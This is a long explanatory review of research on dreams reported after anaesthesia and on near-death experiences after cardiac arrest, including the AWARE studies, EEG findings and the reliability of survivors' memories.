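The evidence for a real effect on dreaming is strongest for ketamine. Every study in which at least 65% of patients reported dreams used ketamine or a related drug, and ketamine produced more dream reports than other drugs in five of seven direct comparisons. But the experiment in which everyone dreamt on ketamine and nobody did on propofol had only six people on each drug, so the true rate for propofol could still be as high as 39%.

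The review also concludes that propofol produces more dreams than most inhaled anaesthetics. The difference may come from how patients wake. Leslie, Sleigh and colleagues (2009), in *Dreaming and Electroencephalographic Changes during Anesthesia Maintained with Propofol or Desflurane*, suspected that the older, longer-acting gases delayed waking or caused more amnesia. They randomly assigned 300 patients to propofol or to desflurane, a gas that wears off quickly, and interviewed them as soon as they were oriented. The rates were similar, at 27% with propofol and 28% with desflurane. *The effect of preoperative suggestions on perioperative dreams and dream recalls* found no significant difference between three combinations of propofol, etomidate and sevoflurane, with rates between 26% and 40%.

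Dexmedetomidine lowered dream recall in three clinical studies but produced more dream reports than other drugs in three experiments. In the experiment with the highest rate of dream reports, 23% of participants also reported awareness of their surroundings, so some were probably only lightly sedated.

If patients report dreams more often after one drug than another, the drugs could as easily differ in their effects on memory as on dreaming. For example, patients given scopolamine, which impairs memory, reported fewer dreams than those given atropine. Differences in content are better evidence that a drug shapes the experience, since forgetting alone would not make people on ketamine describe floating or leaving the body more often than people on propofol.

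### Waking people from deep sedation in Oslo

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, nearly eliminated the delay. They gave 20 healthy volunteers propofol in increasing steps until loudly calling their name and pinching the muscle between neck and shoulder roused them only partly. After several minutes of rest and about ten of recording, a researcher woke the volunteer and asked, "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?" The propofol infusion continued throughout. The team did this up to three times with each person, 52 times in all.

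Twelve awakenings produced vivid reports, including one from a volunteer who had been "part of that wolf pack". Others produced a few fragments, a mumble or no reply. The team combined the answers to both questions and classed 24 awakenings as "experience", 5 as "no experience" and 23 as uninformative. The share of awakenings that followed an experience depends on what the 23 would have said:

- If none of them had followed an experience, the share would be 24 / 52 = 46%.
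- If all of them had, it would be (24 + 23) / 52 = 90%.
- If they are left out, it is 24 / 29 = 83%.

The last figure is the right one to quote only if people who could not answer had experiences as often as people who could. That is doubtful, because those too drowsy to answer may have been more deeply sedated.

Even the range from 46% to 90% depends on accepting the clear answers as accurate. Volunteers answered "no" to the second question eight times, so the team must have classed at least three of those awakenings as something other than "no experience". Counting all eight as denials would lower the upper limit to 85%. But someone who said no may have forgotten an experience. If only the vivid reports count, the share is 23%.

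To guard against invented answers, the team repeatedly told volunteers that a report of no experience was just as interesting as a dream, held a practice interview, and checked what people said against video and sound recordings. After the questions about experience, they tested volunteers' memory by asking them to repeat five words, and tested for confabulation by asking them to name the countries of eight cities, some of them fictitious. Volunteers could repeat the words and rarely invented a country.

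These checks make it less likely that the volunteers were saying whatever came into their heads. But they don't test memory of the minutes before waking, which matters most. Someone can hold five words for a few seconds and still have stored nothing from those minutes. And someone who admits they don't know which country a city is in may still build a story from a few images, because the story feels like a memory, while naming a country would be a guess.

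The researchers had hoped that the EEG would support the reports. They used two measures of complexity, which reflect how varied and hard to compress a brain signal is. One used the brain's response to magnetic pulses, and the other used the spontaneous EEG in the last minute before waking. Both fell sharply from waking to sedation, but neither distinguished awakenings with a reported experience from those without. The pulse-based score averaged 21.7 before reports of an experience and 27.3 before reports of no experience. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the difference was not significant.

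With only five denials, the study could have missed a real difference. The pulses also ended a minute before waking and covered about ten minutes, during which a short dream could have started and ended. This timing limitation does not apply to the spontaneous EEG. Bajwa and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too coarse, and warn against calling a state unconscious because its complexity is low. Some of the experiences may also have begun only with the shout and the pinch, in which case nothing in the earlier recording would have predicted them.

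### The same men, sedated and asleep

People differ in how well they remember dreams, so the best comparison between drugs and sleep tests the same people in both. For *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, a Finnish team interviewed 39 men after they had been unresponsive under dexmedetomidine or propofol. About 18 weeks later, 37 of them returned after 30 hours without sleep, and the team woke them from NREM sleep and interviewed them again.

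| | After the drug | After NREM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 76 | 73 |
| Described an experience | 69.7% | 64.4% |
| Felt there had been one but could not describe it | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Reported none | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| *Of those who described an experience:* | | |
| Included dream-like content | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| Included elements of the research setting | 88.7% | 78.7% |
| Included a real event from the session that they could not have expected | 5.7% | 6.4% |

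None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was small, and its results are compatible with the drugs producing descriptions 10 percentage points less often than sleep or 20 points more often. The men's lack of sleep may also have altered their dreams or their memory of them.

The similarity makes reports after light drug-induced unresponsiveness about as credible as reports from NREM sleep, but no more credible, because the NREM reports have the same weaknesses.

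A flaw in the procedure turned out to be informative. As soon as a man responded, the researchers asked whether he had had a dream. The full interview followed a brain scan, on average seven and a half minutes later. In 29 of the 76 cases (38%) the two answers did not match:

- Five men's answers changed from "yes" to no remembered content.
- Nine went from "not sure" to a dream.
- Fifteen went from "no" to an experience involving the research setting.

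The five probably forgot. The nine may have recovered a memory during the scan, or fallen asleep and dreamt then. Some of the 15 may not have considered a voice in the next room a dream, or may have heard it only after the first question. So even a few minutes' delay can remove dreams from the record and add new ones.

### Does the dream arise while the patient is coming round?

An anaesthetic lasts for hours, but a dream report may concern only its last few minutes. Stanford Medicine (2024) notes that the dream state its anaesthetists induce may last only minutes, though patients often feel it lasted much longer. One patient remembered her dreams as "full-blown movies". As with Maury's dream about the Revolution, we can infer little about when a dream happened from the length of its story.

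Leslie and her colleagues concluded in 2009 that dreams reported after anaesthesia happen just before waking. In the five minutes before the interview, patients who reported dreams had fewer sleep spindles and more fast EEG activity than other patients, a pattern that resembles REM sleep. Leslie had argued from an earlier study that dreams occur during recovery, when patients are sedated or naturally asleep.

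Other evidence is also consistent with these dreams occurring just before waking. Many of the Omani dreamers placed their dream then, and some said that the anaesthetist had "tried to wake them up" while they were dreaming. Staff do try to wake patients at that point, which helps to date the dream, as the fireworks dated an episode of sleep paralysis. *A transient cortical state with sleep-like sensory responses precedes emergence* reports that a distinct brain state appears just before people respond again after propofol, and such dreams could occur in that state. And 11 of 12 studies found no link between the length of the anaesthetic and dream recall, although a longer one gives more time to dream.

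Most of this evidence would also fit if patients dreamed at various times and remembered only the last dream. Longer operations would then involve more dreams but produce no more reports. The EEG just before waking might show that the brain had become able to store a dream, not that it had just begun to produce one. Both studies that checked found more dream recall in patients who woke with a higher bispectral index, a monitor's score of how awake the EEG looks. That could mean more dreaming or better memory. According to the review, Leslie and colleagues also found more fast EEG activity in dreamers 13 to 17 minutes before waking, which is rather early if the dreams occurred only at the moment of waking.

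The Finnish experiment provides the best evidence against the idea that these dreams occur only as the drug wears off. In the first two rounds, the researchers kept the dose constant and roused the men by calling their names and nudging them. The men described experiences in 31 of 45 interviews (69%). In the last round, the researchers raised the dose by half and then stopped the drug, and the men described experiences in 22 of 31 interviews (71%). Coming off the drug slowly made no visible difference. Being roused might still have produced some of the experiences, but the early reports cannot be of dreams during a gradual recovery, because the dose had not yet been reduced.

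This applies to sedation light enough for a nudge to end it. In surgery, most of the dreams patients report probably come from the last minutes of anaesthesia, since the evidence that dates particular dreams points to that period. Patients may also have earlier dreams that they do not remember, and their reports cannot show how often this happens.

### Suggested dreams and elements of the room

In three of the four studies that tried it, patients who received a suggestion before the anaesthetic, such as imagining a favourite place, reported more dreams afterwards. The suggestion may have shaped a dream or helped patients remember one, but it may also have led them to report a dream they never had. A patient who pictures a beach until the drug takes effect may later remember it as a dream from the time under anaesthesia.

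Patients can report dreams without receiving any suggestion, as 28 of 80 (35%) did in *The effect of preoperative suggestions on perioperative dreams and dream recalls*. In the fourth study, which used ketamine, suggestion did not change how many patients dreamt but made their dreams more pleasant. That result is harder to explain as patients mistaking the memory of an imagined scene for a dream, though those who expected a pleasant dream may have described an ambiguous one more favourably.

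*Bispectral Index Monitoring and Observer Rating Scale Correlate with Dreaming* provides nonverbal evidence. After propofol for an endoscopy, patients who reported dreams had more pleasant facial expressions on waking than those who did not. But a smile shows how someone feels at that moment, and propofol can itself cause euphoria. A good mood on waking might come from a dream, or it might lead a person to remember a dream as pleasant.

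Many reports also include the room or the people in it. One Finnish volunteer described a dream in which he discussed holiday plans with his girlfriend, who was sitting beside him on the scanner bed. About half of the drug reports mixed invented and real elements in this way. The scanner's appearance doesn't show when he had the dream. He had seen the scanner before he lost responsiveness, so he might have dreamed of it from memory, or he might have felt the bed under him.

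Researchers disagree about how to classify reports of dreams that include something happening during the anaesthesia. Some count them as dreams, and others as "near-miss awareness". The same report can therefore raise the rate of dreaming in one study and the rate of possible awareness in another.

### What would date a dream to deep anaesthesia?

A researcher could play one unusual sound, chosen at random from several, while the EEG showed deep anaesthesia, and never play it again. Judges who did not know which sound was played would then try to identify it from the dream reports. If they succeeded more often than expected by chance, the reports would contain information from that period.

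Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol*, describe a design with some of these features. They planned to play series of beeps to volunteers under a steady dose of propofol, then wake them and ask what had been going through their minds and whether they had heard the sounds. The sedation is mild, however, so that the volunteers can answer.

Researchers can question someone only after rousing them, and the deeper the state, the less likely they are to get an answer, as with the 23 uninformative awakenings in Oslo. To rouse a patient from surgical depth, they would have to reduce the drug, and the patient would pass through light sedation before waking. Stanford University's trial *Induction of dreaming with EEG and anesthesia in healthy adults* could help to determine whether dreams come from the deeper state or from light sedation. It compares a brief loss of responsiveness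 under propofol with light sedation throughout. If light sedation alone produced similar dreams, the final phase of an anaesthetic would be enough to explain what patients report.

Even if a sound played during anaesthesia appeared in a dream, the patient might have had the dream during recovery, because the brain might store the sound without any experience and use it half an hour later. To test for this, researchers could play different sounds at different depths of anaesthesia, including one just before waking. If only the last sound appeared in dreams, this would favour dreaming during recovery. If an earlier sound appeared in a scene that the patient placed before the later sound, a dream during deep anaesthesia would become more likely, though the order would still come from the patient's memory. If no sound appeared, the patients might have dreamed without perceiving sounds from the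 room.

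## When do near-death experiences happen, and what causes them?

It is hard to tell when a dream reported after anaesthesia took place, and harder still for an experience reported after cardiac arrest, because researchers cannot repeat the event in a laboratory and the patient may stay in a coma for days afterwards. Some survivors describe a near-death experience, typically with features such as peace, a bright light, leaving the body and meeting others. People report these experiences after their lives were in danger or after they believed they were.

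Reports of near-death experiences are older than modern resuscitation. According to *Near-death experiences in non-life-threatening events and coma of different etiologies* (Charland-Verville, Jourdan and colleagues, 2014), a nineteenth-century Swiss geologist collected accounts from climbers who, like him, had survived falls in the Alps. Raymond Moody made the subject famous in the 1970s with his book *Life after Life*, which listed the features survivors mentioned most often.

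### How a scale identifies them

Most researchers now use a questionnaire that the American psychiatrist Bruce Greyson published in 1983. It has 16 questions, each scored 0 (absent), 1 (mild or doubtful) or 2 (definite), so the maximum total is 32. An experience that scores 7 or more counts as a near-death experience.

Charland-Verville and colleagues, at the University of Liège in Belgium, gave the scale to 215 people who had come forward with an account of a near-death experience, and 190 of them scored at least 7. Of those who did, 140 had been in a coma and 50 had been in no danger. The table compares their answers with those of 101 cardiac arrest survivors, whom another team interviewed whether or not they had an experience to report.

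| Feature | After a coma (140) | Without danger (50) | Cardiac arrest survivors (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace or pleasantness | 91% | 90% | 22% |
| Feeling separated from the body | 79% | 74% | 13% |
| Brilliant light | 76% | 84% | 7% |
| Time faster or slower | 75% | 82% | 27% |
| Another, unearthly world | 72% | 70% | 7% |
| A border or point of no return | 61% | 62% | 8% |
| Dead or religious figures | 39% | 34% | 3% |
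| Scenes from the past | 26% | 18% | 5% |

The Liège percentages are high because the team kept only people above the cut-off, and most of them had chosen to report their experience, on average 24 years after it happened. These features were rare among the survivors, who had not volunteered a story.

The cut-off is also fairly easy to reach. Someone who definitely felt peace and joy, and for whom time definitely slowed down, has six points. Slightly sharper senses would bring the total to seven, without any light or any sense of leaving the body. The scale has no question about when the experience took place, so a high score shows only what kind of experience it was.

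### What it takes to date one

Once the heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply at once. van Lommel and Greyson (2023), in *Critique of Recent Report of Electrical Activity in the Dying Human Brain*, summarise recordings from patients whose hearts doctors had stopped briefly during a procedure. The EEG began to change after 6.5 seconds on average and was flat after 10 to 20 seconds. A survivor's experience could therefore come from any of several periods:

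- The seconds before the EEG goes flat, when the person is fainting.
- Resuscitation, when chest compressions send some blood to the brain.
- The hours or days after the heart restarts, when the patient may be in a coma, sedated or delirious.
- The time between waking and the interview, when the patient hears from staff and relatives what happened and may add it to the memory.

A near-death experience that happened while someone was fainting or waking up would fit what researchers already know about dreams and anaesthesia, but one that happened while no blood was reaching the brain would be much harder to explain.

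Usually the only clue to the timing is what the person describes. One survivor recalled a tunnel and a crystal city, then looking up at a doctor giving chest compressions. If the order is right, the city came before the resuscitation ended, but it could have come in the first few seconds or while the compressions were working well. Other accounts suggest a later time. *The brain can exhibit signs of consciousness long after the heart stops* (Hedrih, 2023) mentions a survivor who mistook the sensation of an intravenous line for burning in hell.

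### The first AWARE study

The largest attempts to establish when near-death experiences happen are the two AWARE studies, led by the resuscitation doctor Sam Parnia. The first, *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014), recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests at 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria. Many survivors of earlier resuscitations had said they watched from near the ceiling, so the team put up about 1,000 shelves, each with a picture visible only from above. A triangle on the underside of each shelf would identify patients who had opened their eyes and looked up.

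Only 330 patients lived to leave hospital, and 101 of them completed the full interview. Fewer than half of the interviews took place in hospital, three days to four weeks after the arrest. The rest were by telephone, three months to a year after discharge.

Of the 101 patients, 46 remembered nothing and 46 had memories that did not count as a near-death experience. These were memories of things such as animals and plants, family members, violence, and events that had probably happened after the patient recovered. Nine patients (9%) had a near-death experience, and two of the nine also described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation.

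One of the two was too ill for another interview. The other, a man of 57, remembered an automated voice telling staff to shock the patient. He then felt he was up in a corner of the room, looking down at himself, a nurse and a heavily built bald man in blue scrubs and a blue hat. His medical records confirmed that staff had used an automated defibrillator, and the team judged his description of the people and events accurate.

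Parnia and colleagues concluded that he had been aware for up to three minutes while his brain should not have been working. They based this estimate on the defibrillator, which allows at least two minutes of compressions before it can advise another shock. That interval helps estimate how long the arrest lasted, but his account describes a few moments in the room, and nothing shows that he was aware between them. Nobody recorded his EEG, and he had chest compressions for part of the time. He also said that he saw the bald man again the next day, and that he did not know whether the automated voice had been real. He could have heard the voice during the resuscitation and added the man's face and build to the memory afterwards.

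Both arrests happened in rooms without shelves, so the hidden pictures could not be used to test whether the two patients had watched from above, as they felt they had. Only 22% of all the arrests took place in areas with shelves, so with two such patients the researchers could have expected only about 0.4 testable cases (2 × 0.22). The study is therefore no evidence either way on whether such patients can see a hidden picture.

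### The second AWARE study

In *AWAreness during REsuscitation - II* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023), when a patient's heart stopped at one of 25 hospitals, researchers brought a tablet computer that showed one of ten pictures and headphones that played the names of three fruits. They also measured oxygen in the front of the brain and, where possible, recorded the EEG.

| | AWARE I | AWARE II |
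|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors | 330 | 53 |
| Completed the full interview | 101 | 28 |
| Reported any memory | 55 | 11 |
| Had a near-death experience | 9 | 6 |
| Identified a hidden picture | Nobody could be tested | 0 |

In both studies, about one in twenty of the people whose hearts had stopped were interviewed in full. The rate of near-death experiences looks higher in the second study (21% against 9%), but only 28 people in that study were interviewed in full, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%.

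Parnia and colleagues sorted the memories into four groups. Two patients remembered coming round during the compressions and two afterwards. Three had dream-like experiences, and six had a "recalled experience of death", the team's name for a near-death experience. The groups add up to 13, but only 11 people reported memories, so some must belong to more than one group. The memories of coming round during compressions are the most useful for timing, because survivors described pressure, pain, being bounced by the compressions, or staff talking, which can come only from the resuscitation itself. Chest compressions can evidently support some connected consciousness, even in patients who give no sign of it.

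Nobody identified the picture, but only six people had near-death experiences, and zero out of six is compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. Some of the six may also never have felt that they were looking down at the bed. One of the 28 identified the fruits, whereas Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* reports that nobody recalled the sounds. Both accounts may be right, since someone can guess the fruits correctly without remembering hearing them.

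The EEG results attracted the most attention. *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation (rSO2)* (Huppert, Roellke and colleagues, 2026) analyses them in more detail. The team monitored 85 patients and got usable recordings from 53. The EEG was suppressed in 47% of the samples and abnormal (for example, seizure-like) in 13%. In the other 40% it was near normal, with delta waves in 22%, theta in 12% and alpha in 6%. Delta and theta waves appeared up to 60 minutes into resuscitation and alpha waves up to 35 minutes, but only when enough oxygen was reaching the brain. Patients with alpha waves were more likely to regain a heartbeat.

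These recordings show that the cortex can resume some activity during long resuscitations, but they provide little evidence about near-death experiences. More than half of the near-normal samples were delta waves, which are typical of deep sleep. The 53 patients with usable EEG were a different group from the 53 survivors. Greyson (2024) pointed out in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, a letter about the study, that only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data, and neither remembered anything. The press release from NYU Langone, Parnia's hospital, obscured this by presenting the survivors' memories and the monitored patients' brain activity as if they came from the same people.

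### Stopping the circulation on purpose

Surgeons sometimes have to stop the circulation completely, for example to repair the main artery from the heart. They first cool the body so that the brain needs less oxygen. These operations have a known start and finish, and the patient usually survives, which removes two of the main difficulties of studying cardiac arrest.

Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tested whether Parnia's methods would work during this procedure. They recruited 36 patients, whose temperature fell to about 20°C on average. Headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes, starting five minutes after the circulation stopped. Researchers interviewed 35 of the patients, typically six days later.

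None of the 35 remembered the words or the pictures. When asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three of them named the right ones. Ross and colleagues call this possible implicit learning but admit that chance could explain it, because apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits people would name. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure how often people who had not had an operation would guess correctly. Chance could also explain the single success in AWARE II.

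Three patients remembered something from around the time of the operation. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place. Another was annoyed by Australian voices shouting. The third described laughter and someone endlessly repeating a doctor's name, and pointed outside the intensive care room to show where the laughter had come from. That memory almost certainly dates from recovery, and nothing in the other two shows that they date from the minutes without circulation.

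Equipment problems left only nine patients with usable EEG. Three of them showed delta waves while their circulation was stopped, although their EEG was flat in the five minutes before and the five minutes after. Ross and colleagues treat the waves as a possible sign of consciousness. It would be odd, though, for a cold, anaesthetised brain to become active when its blood supply stopped and to stop when the supply returned, so electrical interference is a serious possibility. None of the patients with memories had a usable EEG. The study showed that the test can be done, and a larger study with reliable equipment could be much more informative than further studies of emergencies.

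### Recordings from dying rats and patients

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin's team at the University of Michigan published recordings from rats with electrodes inside their skulls. Within 30 seconds of the rats losing oxygen, fast gamma activity rose sharply and different parts of the brain became more synchronised. Many people took this as a possible explanation of near-death experiences. But rats cannot report an experience, so the recordings show only that the brain may become more active before its activity stops.

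Two later studies looked for the same thing in people. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (2022) describes an 87-year-old man with bleeding around the brain whose heart stopped during an EEG recording. After his heart stopped, gamma activity fell in absolute terms but made up a larger share of the remaining EEG activity. In a commentary on the case, Greyson, van Lommel and Fenwick questioned whether all the signals came from the brain and whether his heart had stopped when the team thought it had.

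Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, examined four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Gamma activity surged in two of them, most strongly towards the back of the brain, in areas that many researchers associate with dreaming and out-of-body experiences. Van Lommel and Greyson object that both patients had epilepsy and that their hearts were still beating, faster than before. These patients had too little oxygen, whereas a patient in cardiac arrest has no blood flow at all.

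The objection limits what the recordings show about cardiac arrest, but it does not affect the narrower finding that a brain short of oxygen can become more active for a time, at least in some patients. We do not know whether these two people experienced anything, and the same would be true of anyone who was recorded but did not survive.

### Low oxygen and the Liège model

The Liège group, led in this work by Charlotte Martial, has combined many earlier proposals into a model called NEPTUNE. Its physiological part runs roughly as follows:

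1. Breathing or blood flow fails. Oxygen in the brain falls and carbon dioxide rises.
2. Nerve cells run short of energy. According to *The infinity object* (2026), the pumps that keep sodium and potassium in balance begin to fail, the cells lose their electrical charge, and calcium inside them triggers a release of transmitters such as serotonin, glutamate and dopamine.
3. The changed chemistry makes some regions of the cortex overactive, particularly towards the back, where the brain combines vision with the sense of the body's position.
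4. The person has vivid images, feels outside the body and may feel calm. Psychological differences, such as a tendency to feel detached under stress, affect who has the experience.

In the best direct test, which Martial's group published in 2024, healthy volunteers made themselves faint by breathing rapidly, standing up quickly and straining against a closed airway while the team recorded their EEG. The volunteers then described anything they had experienced. Of the 22 people whose recordings the team analysed, eight scored at least 7 on Greyson's scale. During the faint, these eight had more delta, theta and beta activity in their EEG than the other 14.

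The experiment shows that a brief loss of blood flow to a healthy brain can be enough to produce an experience of this kind, and that the experience does not need minutes to develop. The volunteers were unresponsive so briefly that its timing is known unusually well, though it may have come as they lost or regained consciousness. Eight people are too few to establish which brain rhythms matter.

There is less evidence from real emergencies. *Near‐Death Experience During Emergency Ketamine Use* (2025) cites a study of people resuscitated outside hospital, in which those who had near-death experiences had higher carbon dioxide levels. The gas may help cause the experience. But carbon dioxide in the breath also rises when chest compressions move more blood through the lungs, so patients with high readings may have had brains that were better supplied with blood and more able to store a memory.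 Nobody has measured neurotransmitters in the brain of a person who later described a near-death experience.

Some popular physiological explanations have weaker support. One is that people see a tunnel because the retina loses its blood supply, which narrows their field of vision. *Near-death experiences between science and prejudice* objects that in cardiac arrest the brain fails before the retina, and that people who faint usually describe blurring, greying or blackness. Another is that the dying brain releases the psychedelic drug DMT. Kayış (2026), in *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, reports that DMT rose in the visual cortex of animals after cardiac arrest, but accepts that there is no evidence of enough DMT in humans to cause hallucinations.

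### Ketamine, and experiences without danger

Ketamine dreams can involve floating and leaving the body, and they resemble near-death experiences closely enough to suggest a shared mechanism. Ketamine blocks a type of glutamate receptor, and glutamate also has a role in the Liège model. Emergency doctors use ketamine, which complicates research because an experience after an accident may come from the drug, the injury or both.

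Low oxygen is a harder explanation to apply to the near-death experiences of the 50 people in the Liège survey who had been in no danger. Thirteen had been asleep, eleven had fainted, five had been meditating and three had taken drugs or alcohol. Their average score was 17, against 16 for people who had been in a coma, and no feature was significantly more common in either group.

Part of this similarity comes from the method. The team included only people who scored at least 7 on the standard scale, which excluded anyone whose experience was very different. Charland-Verville and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people who had really been close to death more often described a bright light and heightened thinking, and another in which they more often described meeting dead relatives. Still, the survey shows that someone asleep in bed can have an experience that the scale cannot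 distinguish from one reported after a coma, so lack of oxygen may be one cause but is not a necessary one.

*The infinity object* suggests that the terror of expecting to die may release many of the same transmitters without any physical damage. This would explain the falling climbers, but not the sleepers and meditators, who had no reason to expect death. The model can still be right if several causes lead to the same state of the posterior cortex, but its supporters need to show that this state occurs in all these cases. So far they have mostly inferred it from the experiences themselves.

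### The link to sleep paralysis

The American neurologist Kevin Nelson proposed that near-death experiences come from features of REM sleep breaking into waking. He suggested that a threat to the heart or breathing pushes the brainstem's arousal system into a mixture of REM sleep and waking, as in sleep paralysis. A frightened or fainting person would then lie still, appearing dead, while having dream-like experiences.

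In 2006 Nelson's team compared 55 people who had had a near-death experience with 55 who had not. About 60% of the first group reported sleep paralysis, or seeing or hearing things that weren't there while falling asleep or waking up, compared with 24% of the second group.

The difference is large, but it shows a tendency in the person, not the state of the brain during the emergency. People who talk about one unusual experience may be more willing to report others. The questions also covered the person's whole life, so the near-death experience might have disturbed their sleep afterwards. If the hypothesis is right, people who already have sleep paralysis should be more likely to report a near-death experience after a later cardiac arrest. Researchers could test this by asking patients with known heart disease about their sleep before any arrest happens.

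The emotions also differ. Most people who have sleep paralysis report fear, whereas about 90% of the Liège participants felt peace and only two of the 190 described a negative experience. This difference does not rule out a shared mechanism, because someone who has collapsed may not notice the paralysis that a person waking from sleep struggles against. But REM intrusion explains the floating and the sense of a presence better than it explains the calm.

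### The argument for consciousness beyond the brain

Greyson, van Lommel and others think that no account of this kind can succeed, because some people have lucid experiences when their brains cannot produce any. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. During cardiac arrest the EEG goes flat within about 20 seconds and stays flat until the heart restarts.
2. A brain with a flat EEG cannot produce lucid experience.
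3. Some survivors had lucid experiences while their EEG was flat, as their accurate descriptions of the resuscitation prove.
4. Consciousness can therefore occur without the brain activity that normally accompanies it.

There is good evidence that the EEG goes flat within about 20 seconds when the heart stops and nobody treats the patient. Van Lommel and Greyson go further and say that all 562 survivors in four earlier studies "must have had a flatline EEG" because their arrests lasted longer than 20 seconds. Nobody recorded those survivors' EEGs, so this is an inference from other patients. Van Lommel and Greyson also cite recordings that stayed flat during chest compressions, but AWARE II found near-normal rhythms in 40% of its samples.

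Greyson's letter questions whether the team could distinguish brain activity from muscle activity and the effects of compressions. That is a fair concern, but the rhythms were linked to measured oxygen, which suggests that at least some were real brain activity. According to *Lapses of the Heart* (2023), areas of the brain with no blood flow, low flow and increased flow can also exist side by side for a time, which could allow activity in limited regions. So a flat EEG is likely during part of most arrests, but nobody can assume that it lasts throughout a particular one.

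Even a flat recording does not quite establish that the brain is inactive, because scalp electrodes detect large groups of cells near the surface firing together and can miss weak or deep activity. This leaves a little doubt about the second step. Still, most neuroscientists would agree that a cortex without detectable activity for several minutes is very unlikely to support a detailed, coherent experience. If such an experience could be firmly dated to that period, it would be a serious problem for their view.

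The argument therefore depends on when the experience happened. Van Lommel and Greyson argue that patients' accurate perceptions place it in the middle of the arrest, outside the first and last seconds. But an accurate detail shows only when the patient took in that detail. A survivor who correctly describes a defibrillator and also a long journey to another world could have experienced the journey during recovery and joined the two in memory.

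Defenders sometimes reply that so much could not happen in the few seconds available. Kayış suggests that the dying brain packs so many events into those seconds that they feel endless. Evidence from lucid dreams counts against this, since dreamt actions take about as long as waking ones. But a remembered story can seem long without having taken long, and Maury's dream of the guillotine may be an example. The experience could also happen during the days of recovery, which leave time for one of any length.

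The case of Pam Reynolds, an American singer, shows the difficulty. In 1991 surgeons in Arizona cooled her body to about 16°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head to repair a swollen artery at the base of her brain. Her EEG was flat, and her brainstem did not respond to loud clicks from earpieces. She later said that she had left her body and watched the operation. She correctly reported that the bone saw looked like an electric toothbrush and that a woman had said her blood vessels were too small. She also described dead relatives and a tunnel of light.

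The saw and the conversation took place more than two hours before the surgeons stopped her heart. She was under ordinary general anaesthesia, and her brain was still receiving blood and had not yet been cooled. Some patients are aware during anaesthesia, and a few remember it. She may have heard the conversation in the gaps between the clicks and felt the saw's vibration through her skull. Defenders of her account reply that she was deeply anaesthetised, that her eyes were taped shut and that the clicks should have drowned out speech. These points make it surprising that she perceived anything under anaesthesia, but she did so before her EEG went flat. She placed only the light and the relatives in that later period, and nobody could check them. The cardiologist Michael Sabom, who published the case, first interviewed her about three years after the operation.

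A case from van Lommel's 2001 study of 344 resuscitated patients has similar gaps. A man who arrived in a coma later correctly told a nurse where his dentures had gone after the nurse removed them during resuscitation. He had been receiving chest compressions, and he could have felt the nurse remove the dentures, heard them being put away, and built up the scene from that. No EEG shows what his brain was doing. The account is still puzzling if he described things he could neither have heard nor felt, but the researchers relied on the nurse's memory, with no record made at the time.

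Van Lommel and Greyson also point to people who met someone during the experience and learnt only afterwards that this person had died. A documented case would be impressive, particularly if the experiencer had told someone about the meeting before the news arrived. But its strength as evidence would depend on how many people meet relatives who turn out to be alive, or ill relatives whose death they might have expected. Accounts that prove accurate, including descriptions of an operating room, are much more likely to be retold and collected than those that do not.

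Finally, van Lommel and Greyson argue that explaining the brain activity behind an experience does not show that the brain made the experience up. When someone reads a page, electrical signals pass through the eyes and brain, but those signals did not put the words on the page. The argument is correct, but in dreams the brain also produces what the dreamer sees, and surgeons have produced the feeling of leaving the body by stimulating the cortex. We would expect an experience of another world whether that world were real or the brain had made it up. To tell which, researchers need people to report correct information that they could not have got from their senses, inference or later conversation.

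A hidden picture would provide that, if enough people could be tested. In the first AWARE study, two patients in 2,060 cardiac arrests described watching from above. At that rate, researchers would need more than 5,000 arrests, each with a picture in position, to find five people to ask.

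## How reliable is the memory of a near-death experience?

No one has yet identified a hidden picture, so the evidence about near-death experiences consists mostly of what survivors remember. A reliable memory can mean a consistent one, which the person recounts the same way each time, or an accurate one, which matches what happened. An account can stay the same for decades and still be wrong. Researchers have measured how consistent these memories are and how vivid they feel, but have seldom had a record to check them against.

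### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the studies use the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues published in 1988. They wanted to know how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined. The full version has 38 questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. People rate how much they can see and hear in the memory, how clearly they remember the place and the order of events, and how strong their feelings were. On average, they give higher ratings to real events than to imagined ones.

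Shorter versions have 15 or 16 questions. One question asks whether the event really occurred as the person remembers it, on a scale from "100% imaginary" to "100% real". It comes closest to measuring accuracy, but the answer is only the person's own belief.

The questionnaire also can't distinguish a true perception from a hallucination. A man who sees a stranger by his bed during sleep paralysis does not feel that he is making her up, so he may remember her as vividly as a real visitor. A high score suggests only that someone did not invent an experience as they would a daydream.

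### How near-death memories score

*Characteristics of Near-Death Experiences Memories as Compared to Real and Imagined Events* (Thonnard, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2013) compared 21 people who had survived a coma with 18 healthy volunteers. Eight of the survivors had had a near-death experience, six had other memories of the coma, and seven remembered nothing. Everyone rated their memories of two real events and two imagined ones. They also rated a fifth memory, either of the near-death experience, of the coma or, for those with neither, their first childhood memory.

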